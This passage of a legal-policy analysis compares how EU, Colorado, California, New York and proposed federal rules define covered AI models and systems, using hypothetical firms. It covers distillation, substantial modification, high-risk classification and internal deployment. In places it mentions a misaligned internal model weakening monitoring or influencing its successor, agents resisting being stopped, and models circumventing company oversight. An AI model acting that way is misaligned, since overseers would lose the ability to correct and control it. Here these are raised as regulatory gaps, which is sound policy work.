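The Commission also leaves out the compute used to train the parent model, but it can count the compute used to generate the student's training data. Suppose Alder's trillion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens of answers, which Brook keeps private and uses to train a student with 8 billion parameters. The training takes about 4.8 × 10^22 operations. Writing the answers takes about 2 × 10^24, roughly forty times as much. Brook must count both toward the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25, but the total is still below it. Only compute that directly updates the parameters counts toward the lower threshold of 10^23, which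 indicates whether a model is general-purpose at all. The student is below that threshold too, so the Commission would not expect Brook to owe any model duties unless the student turned out to be unusually general.

New York took a different approach at first. Under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), a model distilled from a frontier model was itself a frontier model if the computing for its final training run cost more than $5 million. At the prices used above, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. That version was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, according to Alston & Bird (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March, so the distillation rule was nominally in force for eight days.

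The only models the law stopped covering were therefore distilled ones that cost more than $5 million but used no more than 10^26 operations. Few belonged to firms like Brook, because the 2025 duties applied only to "large developers" that had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company that distilled one model for $6 million had no duties. Alston & Bird thought the law covered OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. The deletion probably served mainly to exempt the smaller, cheaper models that such companies distil from their own largest ones.

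Cooley's account gives only one reason for the change, which is alignment with California. That reason has some merit, since the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* records concern about a patchwork of rules for developers that operate nationally. The deleted definition would also have been hard to apply. It covered a distilled model only if it had "similar or equivalent capabilities" to the larger model, but it included no test for similarity, and distilled models are usually somewhat weaker than the models they are trained to imitate. Developers also train on web text generated by other companies' chatbots, and may not know which model produced it.

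The Center for Data Innovation argues that distillation passes on much of a large model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost, so models with identical capabilities can face different rules. It makes the same argument about quantisation, which stores parameters less precisely, and pruning, which removes some of them. New York's clause, since removed, covered only distillation. Its removal weakens safety, because a distilled model can learn a dangerous skill without learning to refuse requests for it, and it runs on cheaper hardware. But restoring the clause as it stood would still miss a small firm that distils one dangerous model, whereas a test of what distilled models can do would find that model regardless of who made it.

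### When an updated system is still the same system

These rules all assume that one can tell a changed model or system from a new one. To show why this is difficult, Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, uses the example of a hospital where an AI system sorts emergency patients into high and low priority. After an outbreak that mostly affects older people, the provider retrains the model every night for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. The hospital's engineers make further changes that the provider does not directly oversee. Accuracy stays stable, and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians think it needs a full reassessment.

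When a system is updated nightly, each change may be small, but the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification by reference to the initial conformity assessment. The thirtieth version should therefore be compared with the version the provider assessed, not with the twenty-ninth. Changes the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications, so a system can keep learning after its release. This exemption also gives the provider a reason to describe its plans as broadly as the assessor will accept.

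Ferrario proposes a stricter test. A system remains the same system only if it keeps its function, its "trustworthiness profile" (the list of commitments on matters such as accuracy, fairness and explanation) and its overall level of performance against that list. The triage system fails this test unless the provider had planned the new constraints and explanations. The test is useful mainly because it would make providers write down commitments that somebody can check. Taken literally, though, it means that any improvement in performance creates a new system, and a provider that had to pay for reassessment each time would have a reason to leave faults unfixed. Ferrario presents the test as an aid to auditors, not as a compliance procedure.

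The provider has sold the system to twelve institutions. If one hospital's engineers make a substantial modification, that hospital becomes the provider of its copy, and test results from the other eleven may no longer apply to it. Ferrario argues that the Act has no auditable test for whether two systems are the same at a given time. An open model can have thousands of modified copies, so an authority that finds a fault in one would need such a test to know which others to check.

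The federal bill defines "substantial modification" differently, as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model that makes a new assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, such as releasing the weights. Alder would therefore have to publish a new report if it released the weights of a model it had kept on its own servers, even if no parameter had changed. That is sensible, but the bill also uses the term when it lists the modifications whose compute counts towards 10^26 operations, and releasing weights involves no training. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write criteria for the term. New York instead expects each large developer to explain in its own framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report.

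In Europe, the treatment of a modified general-purpose model depends on who modifies it. Anything Alder does to its model after the main training run is part of the same model's lifecycle, and Orrick notes that the final guidelines made explicit that the one-third test applies only to other firms. Alder can't escape its duties by modifying the model, since it has to keep its documentation and risk assessments up to date throughout that lifecycle. But it can gain time, because models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, and the Commission applies that deadline to their whole lifecycle. A much-improved version released in December 2026 could still qualify for the 2027 deadline if it descends from an old enough training run.

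High-risk systems already in use are exempt for longer. According to Mayer Brown, the Act will apply to systems in service before the new deadlines only if their design changes significantly afterwards. If Brook sells its loan-scoring product before 2 December 2027, it may be able to avoid the high-risk duties for years by leaving the design unchanged, even if it has flaws that only a significant redesign would fix.

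## High-risk systems and consequential decisions: definitions by use

Under the EU AI Act, whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, not on how much compute was used to train it. Brook's loan-scoring product would be high-risk even if Brook had trained it on a laptop, while a product that uses Alder's very large language model to write the bank's newsletter is not high-risk.

Definitions by use also give more duties to deployers. A law that counts operations can identify Alder during training, before the model has any customers, but how a system is used often depends on the customer. Cairn, the bank, decides whether a low score means a refusal, what else the loan officer considers and whether an applicant can appeal. It is also the only one of the three firms that deals with applicants.

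The US frontier laws give Cairn, the bank, no duties merely for using a frontier model. Under the EU Act, Brook still has most of the duties as the provider, but Cairn must follow Brook's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, keep its logs and tell applicants about it. Before first use, Cairn must also assess the system's effects on applicants' fundamental rights. Colorado gives Cairn an even larger share of the duties than the EU Act does.

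### Two routes into the high-risk class

The first route, Article 6(1), applies to products that other EU laws already regulate, such as lifts and medical devices. The AI must be the product itself or a safety component of it, and the product must require a conformity assessment by an outside body.

The second route, Article 6(2), covers the uses listed in Annex III. They fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses listed under each area count, such as credit scoring under essential services.

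A system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, because its classification depends on the provider's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for consultation in May, exclude systems that score only companies from the credit category. The draft also excludes checks on an owner who backs a company's loan, even though the owner is a person and the check may well look at personal finances. Brook could therefore stay out of the high-risk class by selling only to banks that lend to companies.

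### The exception for systems with little influence

The Commission's 2021 proposal made every system intended for a listed use high-risk, however little it affected the outcome. The Council's 2022 position left out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament's 2023 position instead made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify an authority, which would have had three months to object.

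In late 2023 the negotiators settled on four conditions, any one of which removes a system from the high-risk class. More than a hundred civil-society groups had asked them to return to the automatic rule, and Parliament's legal service had warned that the conditions left too much for developers to decide. The final Article 6(3) lets the provider judge its own system without waiting for an authority to respond, but the provider must document its assessment and register the system in a public EU database.

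In general, an exempt system does not "materially influence" the outcome of a decision. The European Commission's draft includes examples for each condition.

| Condition in Article 6(3) | Could qualify | Would not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Filing visa documents into fixed folders | Marking documents as "useful" or "less useful" |
| Improving finished human work | Flagging contradictions in a completed decision | Proposing a substantially different decision |
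| Detecting patterns in past decisions | Comparing completed benefit checks with earlier ones | Proposing outcomes in live cases |
| Preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions relevant to a benefits case | Recommending how to decide the case |

A system that profiles people can never qualify for the exception. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things about a person, such as reliability, health or finances. Brook's product does this, so it is high-risk even if a loan officer makes every decision. This limit probably matters more than the four conditions, since much of the software for hiring, lending and benefits exists to evaluate people. It can also apply unexpectedly, as in one of the Commission's examples, where a tool checks whether recruiters have departed from company policy. The tool would meet the third condition, but it also evaluates the recruiters'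 personal characteristics, so it stays high-risk.

Two other parts of the draft make the exception harder to exploit. First, adding a human reviewer does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk class. Second, Brook cannot split its product into a document sorter, a summariser and a ranking tool and claim an exemption for each. The Commission would assess the tools together if their combined output influences decisions about individuals.

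The draft also does not let a provider argue that its system is harmless for a reason outside the four conditions. This makes the exception more predictable, but it excludes harmless systems whose unusual functions fit none of the conditions.

### What the Omnibus changed and what it postponed

The Digital Omnibus of July 2026 changed parts of the product route but not the Annex III list or the four conditions. Besides the new definition of "safety component", it added three paragraphs to Article 6, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. The first puts the preamble's exclusion of convenience and performance features into the article. The second cancels that exclusion if the AI's failure would endanger health and safety.

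These paragraphs do not quite match the definition, which also covers danger to property. For example, an AI feature in a domestic boiler might only save energy, but a fault could flood an empty house. The definition seems to include this feature, but the first new paragraph excludes it. The second includes it again only if a flood counts as a danger to "health and safety", and a manufacturer could reasonably argue that it doesn't.

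| Subject | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| Safety components | Changed: narrower definition, with convenience and similar functions excluded unless failure endangers health and safety |
| Products that need an outside assessment only for other risks, such as radio interference | Changed: this assessment no longer helps make their AI high-risk |
| Machinery | Changed: AI in machinery can still be high-risk, but the detailed duties will come from the EU's machinery law |
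| Other regulated products | Changed: the Commission can limit duties where product law gives equivalent protection |
| Annex III uses, the four conditions and the profiling rule | Unchanged |
| Registration of exempt systems | Kept, with less information |
| Duties for Annex III systems | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for AI in regulated products | Postponed from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 |

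The machinery change moves duties from one law to another. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, the Commission must add requirements for AI to the machinery regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. If the Commission meets that date, the maker of an industrial robot should end up with similar duties. If it is late, the robot's AI could be classified as high-risk without the detailed duties applying.

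The change to registration makes exemptions harder for the public to check. The Commission had proposed abolishing registration for exempt systems. The legislators kept it but deleted two items from the required entry, including the short summary of why the provider considers its system exempt. Providers must still name the condition they rely on, but their reasoning is now only in their own files, which authorities can request but a rejected job applicant cannot.

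The Commission had also wanted the high-risk duties to start when standards and guidance were ready. The final text uses fixed dates instead, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The postponed provisions include Article 6, so no system is legally high-risk yet.

The exemption for systems already on sale extends to later copies, so if Brook lawfully sells one copy before the deadline, identical copies that it sells afterwards are also exempt. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they qualify for this exemption.

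### Can practitioners apply the classification?

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), in *Self-Service or Not?*, tested whether people who build and manage AI products can classify them. They built a website that turned the Act's rules into a series of questions and gave it to 78 employees of a global company. Eleven used it on a real project while researchers watched. The other 67 used it alone and then filled in a questionnaire.

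Twenty-one of the 67 participants (31%) reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine of them named the question of whether another EU product law requires an outside assessment. The answer can depend on the details of about twenty laws. In the observed group, only half of those who answered felt confident using the tool without help. Participants had particular trouble with the term "safety component", partly because the machinery law defines it differently. They also found it hard to classify systems that had many functions or whose features were still undecided.

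These figures measure reported difficulty, not mistakes, because Schnitzer and colleagues did not compare the participants' answers with correct ones. A confident participant may have been wrong. The participants all worked for one company with more than 100,000 employees, and researchers sometimes helped the observed group. The study also predates the Commission's guidance and the Omnibus. The new definition of "safety component" may have made one question easier, but a manufacturer still needs to know which product laws apply.

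In 2023, experts at the appliedAI Institute, a German research organisation, classified 106 business uses of AI under the drafts of the time. They found 18% to be high-risk and 42% not, and could not decide on the remaining 40%. That 40% is a poor estimate for today, because the sample did not represent the whole market and the final wording of the exception did not yet exist. Still, it suggests that a lack of legal training isn't the only difficulty.

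### Colorado's two laws

Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, regulated AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. Its definition of "substantial factor" set a lower bar than the ordinary meaning of "substantial" suggests. The system's output only had to assist in making the decision and be "capable of altering the outcome". Two of the law's exclusions, for narrow procedural tasks and for detecting patterns in decisions, came from the EU's exception.

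Technology companies said that Colorado's original AI law would drive business out of the state. After years of negotiation with groups that wanted more regulation, the legislature replaced it before it took effect, according to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, defines its scope by automated decision-making technology rather than AI. This means technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output that helps someone make a decision about an individual. It therefore makes no difference in Colorado whether a credit scorecard counts as AI, a question disputed in Europe. A landlord's program that rejects tenants by a hand-written income rule appears to be covered in Colorado, though it would probably be outside the EU Act.

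The duties apply when the technology is used to "materially influence" a consequential decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than trivial) and must affect the outcome. The 2024 law required only that the output could alter the outcome.

Suppose Brook's product gives an applicant a low score, but Cairn's loan officer refuses the loan only because the applicant has no income. The old test would cover the product, but under the new one Cairn could argue that the score didn't change the decision. That argument might fail, because the law lists "scoring" among the ways an output can affect a decision. Even if it succeeded, its benefit to Cairn would be limited, because Cairn has to notify applicants before it uses the score, when it can't yet know which decisions the score will affect.

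| | Lost | Kept | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination; public statement about their systems; reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Information for deployers on intended uses, training data and known limits | Notice to deployers of material updates; three years of records |
| Deployers | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination; risk-management programme; yearly impact assessment; reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Notice before use; explanation of an adverse decision; correction of wrong data; human review | Thirty-day limit for the explanation; wider record-keeping for three years |

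Mondaq's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* counts the risk-management programmes and impact assessments among the old law's most burdensome requirements. They were also the main duties that made a bank look for problems before anyone complained. Most of the remaining duties are to inform applicants or to help those who have already lost something.

The new law still requires human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable", whereas the 2024 law required it where "technically feasible". A deployer could therefore argue that review would cost too much. However, the new law also requires the reviewer to be trained, to have the authority to overturn the decision, to consider the primary evidence and not to "default to the system output".

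Both firms can still be liable under existing discrimination law. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* explains that liability depends on each party's relative fault, and that a contract between Brook and Cairn cannot shield either firm from liability for its own discrimination. Brook therefore still has some reason to test for bias, even though the separate duty is gone.

The definition of "developer" also puts more of the compliance work on the bank. If Cairn builds its own scorecard and doesn't supply it to anyone else, it is only a deployer. If Brook builds Alder's model into the product without Alder's "actual knowledge", that does not make Alder a developer. A laboratory that wants to stay outside the law's scope therefore has a reason not to ask what its customers are building.

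The new law covers fewer kinds of decision than the 2024 law because it omits legal services. It also makes allowances for particular industries, including health care, insurance and lending (Holland & Knight, 2026). Cairn does not have to send a second notice if the notice it must send under federal credit law already contains everything Colorado law requires.

### California's two definitions

California regulates automated decisions through two sets of rules, and they treat human involvement in opposite ways.

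The state privacy agency's rules cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Technology substantially replaces it if a business uses the output without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. An earlier draft also covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision, but the agency dropped that provision in 2025. From 1 January 2027, businesses that use covered technology must give notice, explain the decision on request and often let people opt out.

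The Civil Rights Council's employment rules, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes a decision about an employment benefit or "facilitates" a human's decision. When a recruiter reads a score and then decides, these rules apply but the privacy agency's do not. The Council could use a broad definition without adding much burden, because its rules mainly explain how existing discrimination law applies and require employers to keep records for four years. The privacy agency's rules give people new rights, and the agency narrowed its definition after businesses objected to the cost.

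If Cairn's loan officer seriously reviews every score, the bank has no duties under California's privacy rules on automated decisions. It would still have to provide notices and explanations in Colorado, and the officer's role would not affect how the system is classified in the EU.

### What happened in New York City

New York City has used a test of this kind the longest. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer that uses such a tool must obtain an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

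The city's rules interpret the phrase narrowly, so that it applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a human's. Suppose Cairn hires staff by giving equal weight to a tool's score, an interview and a reference. The score does not outweigh either of the other two, so the bank does not have to have the tool audited. It would have to if it raised the weight of the score to 40% and lowered the others to 30% each.

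For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search for the documents that 391 employers would have to publish if the law applied to them. The investigators found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). An employer can appear in both counts.

An employer with no audit report might have no tool, might have decided that its tool did not substantially assist anyone, or might be ignoring the law. Because an outsider can't distinguish these cases, the numbers do not show that 95% of employers broke the law, and Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". The students may also have missed documents that were hard to find, although a job applicant would also have trouble finding them.

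In December 2025, an audit by the New York State Comptroller gave stronger evidence of weak enforcement. The city's consumer department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but state auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department relied largely on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of them. The 17 cases are only potential violations, partly because the auditors also had trouble establishing how an employer used its tool.

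Critics conclude from this history that a test of human involvement lets employers exempt themselves. The employer knows how much weight its recruiters give a score, but the applicant does not. New York does not require an employer that considers itself exempt to tell anyone or write down its reasons. A recruiter who is formally free to ignore the score may also follow it almost every time.

Businesses reply that a wider test would cover ordinary office software. If the law covered any software that helps a human decide, a recruiter who sorted applicants by years of experience in a spreadsheet would need a bias audit. Colorado addresses part of this problem by excluding spreadsheets that require human analysis and use no machine learning. The exclusion covers the recruiter's sorted list but may not cover a spreadsheet whose hand-written formula scores every applicant and hides the lowest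 half.

The stronger objection to a wide test is its cost. Combined with an expensive duty, such as an annual audit, it would make many employers pay for compliance on tools that rarely change a decision. But New York could keep its narrow test and still prevent employers from silently exempting themselves. It could require those with a scoring tool to record, for inspectors to check, why they think they are exempt, as providers must under the EU's exception.

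### An agent with no fixed purpose

All these definitions work best for a product with one use. Suppose Alder sells an agent that can read files, send email and use a web browser, and advertises it for any office task. A manager at Cairn asks it to rank 200 job applicants, then interviews the top ten.

DLA Piper (2026) reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot are automatically high-risk because users can choose any purpose. Under the draft guidelines, a tool presented as broadly applicable is high-risk unless the provider excludes high-risk uses. The European Commission would require that exclusion to be consistent across all of the provider's materials, so stating it in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising shows the tool sorting job applications.

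| Law | Is the agent covered? | Who owes the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if Alder does not consistently exclude hiring | Yes, on the draft guidelines | Alder as provider, with some for Cairn as deployer |
| EU AI Act, if Alder clearly excludes hiring | Yes, once Cairn gives it that purpose | Cairn, as the new provider |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes, since the ranking affects who gets an interview | Cairn |
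| California privacy rules | Probably, for the applicants whom nobody reviews | Cairn |
| New York City law | Probably, since the ranking alone selects the ten | Cairn |

The California and New York laws probably apply despite the manager's involvement, because the manager steps in only after the agent has removed 190 people. If the manager read all 200 applications and used the ranking as one minor factor, both laws would probably stop applying, though Colorado's might still apply.

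Colorado's exclusion for chatbots appears not to cover Alder's agent in this case. The exclusion applies to technology that answers questions or generates content in ordinary language if nobody markets, configures or intends it for consequential decisions, and if an acceptable-use policy forbids such use. Alder can meet these conditions itself, but the manager intends to use the agent in a hiring decision. Alder would still owe no documentation, because developers owe it only for uses they marketed, configured or contracted for. Cairn would have to explain the ranking to rejected applicants without any guaranteed help from the firm that trained the model.

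The EU draft is better on this point, since a laboratory that sells an agent for everything cannot disclaim the foreseeable uses in small print. But it would be hard to comply with, because Alder would have to prepare the agent for every listed use it had failed to exclude, from marking exams to assessing asylum claims, and no set of tests covers all of them. Alder's practical response would be to exclude the whole list clearly and consistently, which would shift the provider's duties to customers like Cairn. Ferrario recommends that providers describe the intended purpose of every system, including generative ones, precisely enough to test. "Help with any office task" would fail that standard, but a more precise description might leave out much of what customers buy the agent for.

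The Commission's draft would also assess an agent made of several connected parts as one system if the parts together serve a high-risk purpose. The final guidelines were due by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). The Commission does not appear to have adopted them by early December.

For alignment, the more serious limit is the list of high-risk uses in Annex III. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it can do nothing else, but writing software, running experiments on other AI models and resisting attempts to stop it do not make an agent high-risk, because the list includes no matching use. The Omnibus mentions agentic AI only in a list of technology codes for the bodies that assess high-risk systems. The Commission can add uses to Annex III only within the eight existing areas, so Parliament and the Council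 would have to amend the Act to make autonomous AI research a high-risk use.

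## Placed on the market, deployed or used internally: when the duties begin

A model can meet every technical definition in a law while its developer has few duties, because many duties begin only when the developer supplies the model to someone else. Suppose Alder trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and keeps it for its own engineers. The model counts as a frontier model in the United States, and its training used twelve times the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. But Alder has not sold the model or published its weights, and nobody outside the company can use it.

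AI laboratories keep their best models to themselves for a while before releasing them. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. It also cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that in early 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones.

Before its release, a model may write the code that trains its successor, with access to the company's algorithms and monitoring tools. A misaligned model could weaken the monitoring or influence the successor, and a safety report due at release would come too late to prevent this. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, lists AI that fully automates AI research among the problems the state has yet to address.

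### Supplying a model and supplying a system

Most duties under the EU AI Act start with "placing on the market" or "putting into service". Placing on the market means making a system or a general-purpose model available in the Union for the first time. Making available means supplying it for distribution or use "in the course of a commercial activity", whether or not anyone pays. Putting into service means supplying a system for its intended purpose, either to a deployer for first use or "for own use in the Union".

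The Act uses the term "put into service" only for systems, including in its scope article. A firm can therefore apparently bring a system under the Act by using it, but a model only by placing it on the market.

The difference matters because Alder would owe almost nothing for the agent as a system, since AI research is not on the list of high-risk uses. The duties to evaluate a model, reduce its systemic risks and protect it from theft fall on the model's provider.

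### The argument that internal use counts

Pistillo's argument is fairly easy to make for systems, since the definition includes "for own use". The Act also applies to deployers in the Union, including a laboratory that uses its own system there. Its rule on output used in the Union could even cover research results that a laboratory's AI agent in California produces for staff in Dublin.

The argument for models needs four steps:

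1. A laboratory that gives its staff an AI system for their own use in the Union puts that system into service.
2. A laboratory that uses a model internally almost always builds it into a system, because the model needs an interface, tools and permissions to do useful work.
3. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts the system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market".
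4. Internal use therefore places the model on the market, and the duties for models apply.

The argument depends most on step 3. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it, and the scope article mentions "putting into service" only for systems. Pistillo cites a case in which the EU's Court of Justice accepted that recitals may clarify a rule. But elsewhere in the commentary, Pistillo discounts a different recital because it would depart from the Act's articles. An opponent could raise the same objection to Recital 97, which arguably extends the meaning of "placing on the market" instead of explaining it.

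Recital 97 also contains an exception, under which the duties for models should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The next sentence supports Pistillo's position, because it provides that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". It is unclear whether "always" cancels the exception for internal processes or only means that such models get no relief once the Act applies to them.

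Alder could also rely on the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which excludes prototypes and research models that are not yet on the market. But Recital 97 limits this exclusion to models used for the *sole* purpose of research or prototyping, so it would not cover a model that also drafts Alder's contracts or fixes bugs in its chatbot.

Pistillo also suggests reading "placing on the market" broadly enough to include a firm's use of a model in its own business. An EU regulation on deforestation defines commercial activity roughly that way. Pistillo concedes that this would leave little difference between the Act's two terms, which is a good reason to doubt the reading.

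If the Act excluded internal models, it would cover a weak hiring tool that Alder built for its personnel department but not Alder's most capable model. This strange result is also an argument for reading the Act to cover internal models, though it may be a better reason to amend the Act than to stretch its wording.

### The Commission's position

The European Commission counts some, but not all, internal use as placing a model on the market. In its published answers, it includes use for "internal processes essential for providing a product or service to third parties", or for processes that affect people's rights in the Union. The law firm Freshfields lists internal processes among the Commission's examples, alongside access through an API, a mobile app or a physical copy.

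An agent that maintains the chatbot Alder sells would probably meet this test, but it is less clear whether one that only designs next year's model would. Alder could argue that today's customers don't depend on that agent, and the Commission could reply that next year's model is a product too. A laboratory with no customers and no product plans could argue convincingly that its processes are not essential for supplying anybody. The Commission's answers are not binding, and Pistillo still regards the question as open.

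The dispute matters less for a model headed for the EU market. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. If the provider contests the classification and loses, the Commission counts the systemic-risk duties from when the model crossed the threshold, normally during training. This reading is hard to reconcile with another sentence in Recital 97, which says the duties for model providers should apply *once* the model is on the market. But it is consistent with the Act's code of practice, whose signatories agree to manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, including before release. The code also treats the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

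The EU gap is therefore widest for a laboratory that never intends to release its model in Europe. Such a laboratory could avoid the duties even under Pistillo's reading by also keeping the model and its output away from its European staff.

### Research on a model and research by a model

Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development *on* a system or model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. The exemption covers Alder's early experiments and at least some of the training. If internal use counts as putting a system into service, the exemption ends when Alder's engineers start using the system for their work.

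Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a developer makes and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption could cover research done *by* a model, so an AI that automates AI research might qualify.

The Act does not define scientific research, but one of its recitals contrasts it with "product-oriented" research. Pistillo borrows a distinction from the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, in which scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product-oriented research includes scaling up production in a pilot plant. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not an agent that makes Alder's training runs more efficient.

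The analogy is helpful but not decisive. Pistillo points out that the particle collider at CERN is both scientific and enormous. The EU's data-protection regulation also calls for a broad interpretation of scientific research, including privately funded work and technological development, and a laboratory would prefer that interpretation. A test based on purpose is also hard to apply, because a general finding about how models learn may end up in a product two years later.

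Alder's model fails the "sole purpose" condition if Alder also means to sell it. A laboratory that built a model only to do AI research, and never sold access, would have a much stronger claim to the exemption. That is unfortunate, because such a model is close to the case that most worries alignment researchers.

### What "deploy" means in the US texts

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets a third party use, modify or copy the model, or combine it with other software. The New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, uses the same definition. The federal FRONTIER Act bill adds only a reference to interstate or foreign commerce. All three exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

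Internal use is therefore not deployment. Use by partners and selected customers is harder to classify. If Alder lets a cloud partner use the model to write the partner's own software, Alder has deployed it. If Alder gives forty chosen customers a "research preview", deployment depends on whether they are mainly testing the model or mainly using it, and Alder would be tempted to describe their use as testing.

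The main duty that begins at deployment is to publish a report on the model. Developers do not need anyone's permission to deploy. The original RAISE Act banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Cooley notes that the March 2026 amendments removed the ban.

Several duties begin earlier. A large frontier developer (one that also meets the law's financial threshold) must publish a safety framework and follow it, even if it has released nothing. In both states, the framework must explain how the developer reviews its safeguards before deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Neither law defines "extensively", so Alder might call its first few months of internal use a limited trial. Even so, the framework must cover the risks of internal use in general, including the risk that a model gets around the company's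 oversight.

The federal bill drops the word "extensively", which makes it stricter, because the framework must cover any decision to use a model internally. It is looser on models that circumvent oversight, which it does not expressly mention.

The duty to report incidents does not depend on deployment either, and the reporting forms in both states must include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. In New York and under the federal bill, a large developer may not even develop a frontier model without filing a statement that identifies the company, its main owners and its contacts.

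### Regular summaries of the risk from internal use

All three texts require large developers to send the government summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The recipients are California's Office of Emergency Services, a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services and, under the bill, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. In California and New York, these summaries are the authorities' main regular source of information about unreleased models. Under the bill, the licensed organisations that assess very large developers would also have to cover internal use in their reports to the Under Secretary, at least every six months.

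Small differences in wording affect how useful the required assessment summaries are. In California, a developer can choose another "reasonable" schedule by informing the state, while New York's office and the federal Under Secretary would have to agree to the change. The state laws also require a summary of "any" assessment, so a developer that had assessed nothing might claim that it had nothing to send. The developer's duty to follow its own framework, which must describe how it assesses the risk, weakens that excuse. The federal wording requires a summary of "an assessment", which leaves less room for the excuse.

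The summaries are confidential, and both states exempt them from public-records laws. This is sensible for details that would help a thief or an attacker, but outside researchers cannot check how good the summaries are.

### The federal power to stop internal use

Neither state law expressly allows an official to order a laboratory to stop using its own model. The FRONTIER Act bill would allow the Secretary of Commerce to do so through emergency orders against imminent catastrophic risk.

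Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, an order could stop short of a full shutdown by barring a model from one purpose, such as training other models, or by allowing internal use only with certain security measures. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, so Alder could not avoid an order by using the suspended model to train a new one.

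The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this step in an emergency. The developer would then have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to decide within thirty days of the request. Courts could not review a provisional order before the final one, except on constitutional grounds. A person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

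The bill would also make this the only way for the federal government, including the president, to restrict a frontier developer's model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary were unwilling to act, no other federal official could use a different law for that purpose unless Congress had expressly linked that law to this section. This would protect developers from improvised orders, but it would also make federal restrictions depend heavily on one official's judgement.

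### Who is exempt, and from what

| Exemption | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source release | Fewer duties for models without systemic risk | None | None | None |
| Academic research | Systems and models solely for scientific research | None | Academic research by accredited New York universities; Empire AI, a public-private research consortium | None |
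| Military and national security | Systems used exclusively for these purposes | No exempt firms, but lawful federal activity does not count as a catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California; some reports can stay unpublished for a time |

The EU's open-source exemption frees a model's provider from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, from supplying documents to firms that build on the model and, if the provider is outside the Union, from appointing a representative there. The provider still needs a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content. To qualify, the provider must release the model free of charge under a licence that allows anyone to use, modify and distribute it, and must make the weights and architecture public. Alder cannot use the exemption for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, because it does not cover models with systemic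 risk.

Under the US texts, publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, so an open release starts a duty. It also weakens the federal emergency power. An order would bind Alder, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but apparently not someone who had downloaded the weights and worked alone, even though the order extends to modified versions of the model.

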